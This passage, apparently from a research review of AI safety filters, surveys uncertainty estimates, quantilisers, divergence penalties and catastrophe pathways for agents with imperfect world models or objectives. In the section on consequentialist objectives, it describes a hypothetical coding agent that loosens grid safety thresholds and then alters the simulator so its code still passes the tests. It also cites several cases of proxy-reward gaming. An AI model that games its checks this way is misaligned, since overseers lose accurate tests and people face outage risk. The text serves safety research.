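average squared error = (error of the average prediction)² + variance of the predictions.

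Disagreement between the models measures only the variance in their predictions. The models share their training data and usually their design, so they can make the same error, and adding more models of the same kind will not expose it.

Cao and Bansal observed this when they tested a simulated car in an environment with a slippery zone. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its caution by comparing its safety value with the target used to train that value. This comparison also failed to reveal the slippery zone, because both numbers came from the same faulty model.

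The proposed remedy is to measure the model's errors directly. At every step, the filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over. When the model predicts well, the radius shrinks and the filter seldom intervenes. On the slippery road, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away in time.

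The radius adjusts so that errors exceed it on a chosen share of steps, 20% in these tests. Each time an error exceeds the radius, the filter becomes more cautious, and each time one doesn't, it relaxes a quarter as much. A cap keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often errors can exceed the radius. With the settings from their simulated arm task, the limit is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, with 95% confidence. The proof assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it doesn't rule out the largest error coming just before a crash.

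Cao and Bansal compared the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the model received camera images ten steps old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

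In a simulation where an arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, below even the new filter's, when Cao and Bansal altered the model's timing or delayed its images. However, UNISafe often stopped the arm from finishing the task. Its ensemble's uncertainty estimates were too high here, whereas they had been too low on the slippery road.

Measuring errors also helps only if they appear early enough to act on. The slippery zone changed the car's speed as soon as the car entered, so the filter had a warning before the car reached the obstacle. The car on the icy road would get no warning, because its model makes no visible error until the car brakes.

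### When avoiding uncertainty makes collisions more common

Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty can steer an agent towards danger, because what is hard to predict is not always harmful. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference, tested this with a simulated robot. The robot had to cross a ten-metre square that contained eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It measured distances with lidar, a laser sensor, but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step, the planner compared 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and chose the one with the lowest cost:

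distance to the goal + λ × risk,

plus a small charge for large movements. Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the measure of risk. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

| Measure of risk | No weight (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision probability from a learned predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
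| Predicted time before an obstacle is close | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Uncertainty was almost unrelated to danger in this setting. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall and slightly negative near moving obstacles, whose paths were easy to predict once the robot had seen them. Uncertainty was often higher in open areas with little training data. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps between obstacles, where its predictions were more certain but a small mistake could cause a collision.

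The evidence that the penalty failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. If the two sets of 200 runs were independent, a difference as large as the one between 26% and 34% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions in both sets, which may make the comparison more precise, but the reported significance test compares the penalty with the learned predictor, not with runs that had no penalty.

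The planner's objective was also incomplete, because with λ at zero the cost has no term for collisions. The robot is like the one that counted only travel time and took the corridor past the stairwell. The lidar distance works so well partly because it supplies the missing term, for which uncertainty is a poor substitute. UNISafe avoids this problem by adding uncertainty to a classifier that already recognises accidents.

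The better measures also have drawbacks. The learned predictor needed about 50,000 steps labelled by whether a collision followed, and collecting such labels with real robots means having real collisions. The lidar measure applies only to hazards that a distance sensor can detect, so it would not help with the spilled sweets. It also relies on the world model to predict where the robot will go, so it would be wrong too if the model overestimated how well the brakes work.

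Wang recommends checking any measure of risk against recorded harm before using it. Given a state that led to a collision and one that did not, the uncertainty measure scores the first higher 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The learned predictor does so 97% of the time. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent can't observe everything that matters and costs change abruptly, and says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly elsewhere.

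### How much a filter has to refuse

A filter whose only input is a latent state makes errors wherever a safe and an unsafe situation share that state. Measuring uncertainty does not help, because the predictions of an ensemble with the same input will disagree by the same amount in both situations.

Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions such a filter has to refuse if it is to miss no hazards. They sort recorded actions, which people or programs have labelled safe or hazardous, into cells of similar actions taken from similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe actions.

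The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose the records fall into three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every action in cells B and C, including 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. Refusing only those two cells achieves this minimum. Thirty of the 40 safe actions are in cell B, which the filter must refuse because of two hazards.

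Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball past a block. The camera showed the block, but the block's position changed between runs. They compared three ways of using the safety labels, and set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
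| A classifier added to a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
| A separate encoder for the filter | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

The ordinary world model retained almost no information about the block. Its filter did not distinguish the scenes in any of 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, even though the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter still met its overall target of 2% because collisions with walls were more common and it caught nearly all of them. A designer who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed that the filter accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

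The separate encoder learned only from the safety labels, and its filter separated 86% of the pairs. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, while runs ending against a wall fell from 37% to 6% and runs ending against the block fell from 11% to 1%. With the filter on the ordinary world model, the planner reached 39% of the goals.

The minimum applies only to coarse filters that make one decision per cell. The trained filters in the table could distinguish actions within a cell, and they accepted a few hazards, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with cells twice as large and 37% with cells half as large, and it would fall to zero if every recorded action had its own cell. The overlap is most useful for comparing encoders at the same cell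 size. So far, the comparison covers only one simulated maze.

### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

An ensemble contains a few models that fit the data in similar ways. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes considering every hypothesis that remains plausible, and rejecting an action if any of them gives it too high a probability of harm. The paper compares this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the most worried member's prediction can't underestimate the risk, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

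Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight that reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability of the observed data under the hypothesis, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose that under one hypothesis the car brakes at 8 everywhere, and under another it brakes at 8 on dry roads and 2 on ice. A thousand stops on dry roads are equally probable under both, so they don't reduce the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the first. An ensemble trained on the same stops, however, might contain no model that predicts weak braking on ice.

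Suppose an agent gives a 2% weight to the hypothesis that braking is weak on ice. Under that hypothesis, its plan for driving on an icy road has a 90% chance of causing a crash. Under the other hypothesis, which has a 98% weight, the chance is 0.1%. The weighted average is 1.9%, so a check that rejects plans with a crash risk above 5% would approve this plan if it used the average, but reject it if it used the highest prediction among plausible hypotheses.

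To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the method ranks them by weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is never dropped. The highest prediction of harm among the kept hypotheses is then never below the true probability. The result holds because the data come from the true hypothesis and so seldom count heavily against it. The probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

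The guarantee requires the method to keep extremely unlikely hypotheses. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues tested a case of this size, in which an agent chose among ten actions and any reward above a limit caused an explosion. Over 10,000 runs, a very small α led to few explosions but blocked nearly every action, while an α near 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. Intermediate values performed about as well as a check that used the weighted average, and sometimes worse.

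Any number of odd hypotheses can also fit the same data, such as that the brakes fail on a particular bridge the car has never crossed. An agent that took them all seriously would be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of safe behaviour might help.

They also have no practical way to compute the weights for hypotheses about the real world, and expect to approximate them with neural networks. An agent that searches for approved plans could then exploit errors in the safety check itself by finding plans whose risk the network underestimates, which is another case of model exploitation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their system, Scientist AI, would explain observations without pursuing goals of its own and could block an agent's actions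 when it estimated too high a risk. They argue that more computing power would bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities.

However, more computing power would not supply a missing hypothesis. The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight above zero. If it is missing and the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the weight moves to the hypotheses that best match the distribution of the data as a whole, which may not be the ones that best predict harm. Because collisions are rare in the data, a hypothesis that predicts them badly but predicts everything else slightly better than its rivals can gain nearly all the weight. To protect the agent, at least one plausible hypothesis must therefore predict a high enough risk for each dangerous plan, even if it is wrong about much else.

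## Does limiting search or planning horizon prevent the problem?

A pessimistic agent needs some sign of where its model is wrong, and the car on the icy road gets no such sign until it brakes. Designers can instead limit the optimisation by making the agent plan only a short way ahead, making it less selective among plans, or penalising it for departing from familiar behaviour. None of these limits requires the agent to know where its errors are, but all can make it less useful.

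### Short plans and frequent replanning

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on many short simulations, each starting from a state the agent had actually visited. One task was to keep a simulated one-legged body hopping for 1,000 steps. The method picks recorded states at random and uses the learned model to simulate up to 15 steps from each, rather than all 1,000 from the start. The policy still trains on every stage of the task, but prediction errors build up over at most 15 steps.

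Their analysis shows what determines the best length. Let d be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. Let m be the model's average error per step in the states that the new policy visits, R the largest reward, h the effective horizon and k the number of simulated steps. In simplified form, the new policy's true value falls short of its value in the short simulations by at most

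2R(h²γᵏd + hkm).

The first term is the error from starting in the old policy's states, and it shrinks as the simulations get longer. The second is model error, which grows. Adding a step reduces the first term by hγᵏd and increases the second by hm, so the extra step helps if γᵏd is larger than m. With γ = 0.99 and m half as large as d, the best length is 69 steps.

Designers who know only the model's error on the old data have to assume the worst about the new policy. The theory then sets the model's error under the new policy to the old error plus twice the change in policy. This always exceeds the change in policy, so the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified using the model for a few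 steps.

On the hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the simulations from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. The policy's predicted returns closely matched its real ones, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns, so the optimiser was not systematically selecting behaviour that the model overrated. But each policy also collected new data from the "real" environment, which was itself a simulator where falling over did no damage.

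Planners can apply the same idea while they act. The main version of Spieler and Behnke's planner looks only three steps ahead each time it replans. A wrong prediction about the third step does no harm if a new observation reveals the error while the agent can still act safely.

Some first actions leave the agent with no safe next action. A robot arm that yanks up an open bag of sweets will spill them whatever it does next, and a program that overwrites a file may have no way to restore it. The agent sees the damage in its next observation, when it is too late to prevent it.

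A short horizon can also cause a collision, even when the model is perfect. If the car is doing 20 metres per second on a dry road, looks one second ahead and replans every tenth of a second, its plans reach only 20 metres. Cruising therefore looks safe until the lorry is that close. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second. Looking two seconds ahead would have prevented this. On ice, the car would have to look five seconds ahead, using a model that predicts the ice correctly.

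The safe-horizon theorem has the same weakness, because it limits losses only in the discounted total. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, a harm 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value in both the true and predicted totals.

Designers usually make up for a short horizon by adding a learned estimate of the reward beyond it, as in TD-MPC2. The planner can exploit errors in this estimate, just as it can exploit errors in the world model.

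### Choosing at random among the best plans

A quantiliser can plan over any horizon but doesn't always choose the plan with the highest predicted value. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the probability that a human operator would choose each one. It ranks the plans by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

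Let D(a) be the trusted probability of plan a and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If C(a) is the harm that plan a does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million plans drawn from the trusted distribution is hazardous and q = 0.01, the quantiliser chooses a hazardous plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per decision.

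The proof makes no assumption about the ranking, so the bound holds even if the model, the objective, or both are wrong. The risk reaches the bound only if the model puts every hazardous plan in the top 1%. If the model's errors are unrelated to the hazard, the risk stays at one in a million. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes that other researchers independently developed the same method for planning with a learned world model.

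Picking the top-rated of 100 plans drawn from the trusted distribution has the same bound, because it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. Taylor proved that a quantiliser achieves the highest average rating possible for a given limit on this factor, as the blog post *When to use quantilization* explains. If ratings are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. Taking the best of more candidates also raises the risk, whereas a quantiliser can examine a million candidates and keep the same bound.

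A smaller q gives higher ratings but allows more hidden harm. Suppose that ratings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that no plan is better than its rating, and that trusted plans are on average 0.1 worse than their ratings. The guaranteed performance is then the average rating minus the largest possible hidden loss.

| Fraction kept, q | Average rating | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
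|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

This guarantee fails if some plans can be much better than their ratings, because hidden benefits can then cancel out hidden harms in the average. For example, if one trusted plan in 100 does 1,000 points better than its rating and another does 1,000 points worse, trusted plans match their ratings on average. But a quantiliser whose top 1% consists of the second plan does 1,000 points worse than its rating every time. Carey proves that if neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee. The bound on harm still holds if the designers count harm without subtracting benefits.

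Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping body for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers outperformed the maximising agent on all three tasks. However, only the strictest quantiliser (q = 0.01) clearly outperformed plain imitation, and only on the hopping task. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

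### Many decisions and an unsafe starting point

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in under 17 minutes. If each decision independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being hazardous, the robot has a 63% chance of making at least one hazardous decision in that time. If it sampled its decisions from the trusted distribution instead, the chance would be 1%.

The bound weakens much faster when a hazard requires several actions in a row. If a hazard takes three particular actions and operators choose each one time in 100, they complete the sequence one time in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that selects each action separately could complete it every time, if the model rates those actions highest. Over T actions, such a quantiliser can make a hazard up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it is under the operators.

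Selecting a whole plan at once brings the factor back to 1/q. But the agent can then do no better than an operator's best run in 100, and it can't revise its plan without making another selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming the hidden costs of different decisions are independent. That assumption fails if, for example, a robot meets the same misrated stairwell every day.

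*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that picks at random among states that seem to give a high reward. If 100 states seem to give at least 0.9 and five of them really give nothing, the agent earns at least 0.855 per step on average, as long as it can stay in the state it picks. An agent that always picked the state with the highest apparent reward might earn nothing. In most environments, however, an agent can spend only a small part of its time in the state it picks, which weakens the guarantee.

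All these limits depend on the trusted distribution being safe. To be 95% confident that its hazard rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million recorded decisions without a hazard. The rate also has to hold in the situation the agent is in. For example, ordinary drivers might crash 10% of the time when they haven't noticed the ice. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would then have no useful bound on that road, because 100 times 10% is more than 100%.

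The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests obtaining the distribution by training a model to imitate people. The model could imitate people who are less careful than they believe, or produce behaviour that no person would. Asking it to imitate exceptionally capable people makes the plans more useful but less like the ordinary behaviour that designers had reason to trust.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

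Designers can also let the agent optimise freely but subtract a penalty from its reward for departing from a default policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty used in training language models compares the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) propose comparing the states the policies visit instead.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in where an agent ends up. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of a wrong turn at each step, it has a 9.5% chance of taking at least one in 100 steps. A 1% chance per step barely alters its behaviour in any one state, but raises the chance of at least one in 100 steps to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward overweights the price of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the default looks almost identical at each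 step, but sends the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Their method measures departure as

χ² = Σ [μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)]² / μ₀(s, a),

where μ₀ and μ are the discounted shares of time that the default policy and the new policy spend taking each action in each state. Dividing by μ₀ makes the penalty severe for anything the default policy rarely does.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the default policy's behaviour, and measure both in standard deviations. If the new policy raises the average proxy reward by g, it raises the true reward by at least

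[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute to g. With r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.40. If r is 0.5 instead, the lower bound is −0.13, so the true reward might fall.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. Its bound raises the guarantee in the first example from 0.40 to 0.46. But neither guarantee covers a policy that enters states the default policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

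Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulation. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with both penalties measured by χ².

| Task | Default policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
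| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the default. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster. The penalty on states and actions visited did better than the one on action probabilities in all four tasks. It achieved 86% of the possible improvement for the insulin pump but only 11% for the pandemic response. These figures are for the penalty size that gave the highest true reward, which would be harder for designers to identify if they had only a proxy.

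The experiments tested wrong objectives, and the method is harder to apply when the world model is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues ran each policy in its environment and trained a neural network to estimate how far the states it visited differed from those visited by the default policy. A planner that has not yet acted must predict which states it will visit, using the same world model that may be wrong. The car's dry-road model predicts that it will stop 15 metres short of the lorry, which is a familiar place to stop, so the penalty would be almost zero. A penalty on action probabilities doesn't need this prediction, but would not help either, because the car brakes just as drivers usually do.

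A penalty also allows a rare hazard to become more likely than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 departs from its trusted distribution by a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² divergence of 99. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million hazard could become if other agents departed by the same amounts.

| Limit | Largest possible chance of the hazard |
|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
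| χ² of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |

These are worst cases, in which the agent uses its whole allowance on the hazard. If errors are heavy-tailed, even a tiny allowance can permit an enormous rise in ratings without any real improvement, because rare events add so little to the KL divergence.

### Whether developers would accept the cost

Developers who care only about performance still have good reason to use short simulations. Using them, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged body learned as much from 300,000 steps in its actual environment as a leading method without a world model learned from 3 million. Competition therefore encourages developers to limit simulation length, at least to the length that performs best.

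It is harder to persuade developers to use quantilisers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilisers are probably uncompetitive, because a developer would get more from a larger model trained for longer. Drawing about 100 plans to find one in the top 1% takes 100 times as much computing as drawing one, but narrows the choice only as much as six or seven yes-or-no questions would. This is a blog post's judgement, not a measurement, and a reply suggests that developers could avoid repeating this computation by training a second model on the selected plans.

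Even a developer who adopts a limit has a reason to loosen it. With normally distributed ratings, loosening a quantiliser's limit by reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average rating from 2.67 to 3.37, but it also raises the bound on the hazard from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In 200 test decisions, the developer would clearly see the higher ratings and would have at least an 82% chance of seeing no hazard. Demski and Garrabrant warn that changing such a setting can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers over relying on training alone. However, a developer who loosens the limit benefits immediately, while the harm is rare and may fall on someone else.

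## Could this lead to catastrophe?

In the accidents described so far, one user lost their files and one pedestrian was seriously injured. Even the misrated mortgage securities, which contributed to a worldwide financial crisis, didn't threaten the survival of civilisation. A missed hazard leads to harm on that scale only if several further things go wrong, and each of them needs its own evidence.

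### What must follow a missed hazard

Suppose a program manages an electricity grid, and its world model wrongly predicts that loosening a safety setting is harmless. This error can cause lasting, large-scale harm only if four more conditions hold. The program must be able to change the setting, either directly or through an operator who follows its advice. The damage must spread beyond the equipment that the setting protects. People must fail to correct the problem in time, and society must then fail to recover.

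*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines such conditions one at a time. It counts three outcomes as existential: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A month-long national blackout could kill many people without causing any of these, because the survivors could rebuild. The paper concludes that a defect in an agent's objective is not enough to show that an existential outcome would follow, and the same reasoning applies to a defect in a world model.

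Harm can spread through infrastructure, for example when a blackout disables the communications that repair crews need. It can also occur in many places at once if many systems share a model. Suppose that each of a million cars has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious crash each day. If their errors are independent, about 100 cars crash every day. If they all crash together in a kind of weather that occurs one day in 10,000, a million cars crash in a single day about once every 27 years. The average number of crashes is the same, but no emergency service could cope with a million in one day.

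Switching off a faulty program is often effective, but it doesn't undo what the program has already done. Operators may also hesitate to switch it off if a power grid can't run without it, even though they have the authority and the means.

To keep these stages apart, let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

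P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers outcomes with no sudden disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of influence. The formula is an identity and supplies no numbers, but it does prevent the common mistake of judging a safeguard by Q alone. Suppose a catastrophe occurs in 10 of every 1,000 possible futures and is permanent in two of them, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard prevents seven of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Q falls to 50%, which looks worse, even though the chance of a permanent catastrophe has halved.

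Multiplying safeguards' individual failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail together if some of their failures share a cause. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables them all, they fail together about once in 20 cases.

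### An agent that makes no prediction errors

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows the true environment exactly but has an imperfect objective. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when designers train a system to imitate people.

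In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent's predictions are all correct, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

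In the general model, the agent chooses a policy π, and the environment produces an outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). People assign that outcome a value r*(o) between −1 and 1, but the agent maximises the expected value of a proxy, which the designers fix before the agent learns about the environment. The analysis averages over the environments and human values that were possible at the start.

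Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie on the floor, where it would achieve nothing and leave the world as it was.

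The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but optimises a reward unrelated to what people want. For example, if an untrained network supplied the reward for a superintelligent robot, the robot would rearrange the world into whatever state that network happened to score highest. Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on cases where V̄ and the associated standard deviation σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher.

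Performance counts as *catastrophic* here if the average true reward falls below a chosen safety threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. A catastrophe in this sense need not involve extinction or any other permanent loss.

### How much a safe objective must specify

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns how much information about people's values the proxy must contain. To reach the threshold V†, it needs at least

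(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) bits,

where D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. To find p, take each outcome and ask how likely a fully informed agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The largest of these probabilities is p.

To see where the two factors come from, suppose that few outcomes are safe and that all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups. Only one group is achievable. The designers don't know which one, but the agent will find out and choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The designers therefore need a proxy that tends to give a safe outcome the highest score in every group. This takes D bits for each group, or 1,000 × D bits in total.

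With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the coding agent to require far more. Each of its outcomes is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, so they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

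That estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Fully describing one outcome may take a terabyte, but the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome. This takes a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe. The fraction could be that small if the outcomes include every conceivable log file, most of which would be gibberish. But then the bound depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes.

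The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people and trained models generalise. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, and replaces p with the chance that at least one outcome in a group is achievable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance remains tiny if the outcomes in each group are either all achievable or all out of reach. But if each outcome's achievability is independent of the others', a group of 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being achievable, has a 63% chance of containing at least one that is. The factor 1/p then falls from 1,000 to 1.6.

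The bound is therefore alarming only if designers can't identify a broad class of good outcomes that the agent can reliably achieve. "The grid keeps running as it does today" might describe such a class, but any description that short may also cover outcomes nobody wants.

### Limiting the agent's capability

A further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a limited agent can do better than the contemporary value, V₀, even with a very poor proxy. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for departing from it. For any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some strength of optimisation, with which the agent beats V₀. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies might really be better than others.

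As in the railway example, each policy's probability is proportional to e^(λg), where g is now the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose that, of 1,000 policies, 500 have a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 0.4, and 499 have a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0.6. The last policy has a proxy value of 2 but causes a disaster, with a true value of −1.

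| Strength of optimisation, λ | Average true value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 23% |
| 10 | −0.96 | 98% |

Moderate optimisation gives the best average value, as Goldilocks' Law suggests. But at λ = 2 the disaster is already 13 times as likely as under random choice. The theorem concerns average value, so a designer who tuned the strength of optimisation to maximise that average could be accepting a much higher risk of disaster. It also shows only that a suitable proxy and strength exist, not how to find them.

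### Where this leaves weak optimisers

In this analysis, random behaviour is safe and competence creates the danger, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that weak optimisers can reach hazards. The agent's surroundings explain part of the difference. Marklund and colleagues argue that a coding agent acting at random would struggle even to get a proposed change accepted. The people and checks between the agent and the grid provide most of that protection. An agent with direct control of the grid's settings would need much less competence to cause a blackout, and steering a car at random on a motorway is dangerous.

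The scale of the harm also differs. The robotaxi and the coding assistant did damage through short sequences of ordinary actions. A weak optimiser could cause a global catastrophe this way only if a few such actions could start one and existing systems then spread the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that a single action could start such a cascade in a vulnerable enough system, but asks anyone who proposes a case to identify the first action, how the harm spreads and which barriers fail. It adds that limited systems can create serious risks when they are widely deployed or control important decisions, but this doesn't show that they could cause an existential outcome.

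Past human experience offers some reassurance, but not enough to rule out a catastrophe. If people had carried out a trillion comparable plans without a global catastrophe, an analyst could be 95% confident that fewer than three such plans in a trillion cause one. A planner that picks the best of 100 human-like plans raises that limit at most a hundredfold, to three in 10 billion. At a billion decisions a day, that limit would still allow a catastrophe every three or four days. The true rate is presumably far lower, but an analyst couldn't establish that from this record alone.

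### Why better models need not mean less risk

An agent that knows nothing about its environment achieves little, good or bad. With partial knowledge, it can carry out plans that have large effects while misjudging some of those effects. A nearly perfect model removes most of those mistakes, but it also helps the agent find and exploit any flaw in its objective.

Suppose an agent predicts each step correctly with probability k. It can make a major change to a grid only if five predictions in a row are right, and the change causes an accident if a sixth prediction, about side effects, is wrong. The probability of an accident is k⁵(1 − k). Suppose also that the objective has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous loophole, which the agent can exploit only if 20 predictions in a row are right. The probability that the loophole exists and the agent can exploit it is 0.1 × k²⁰.

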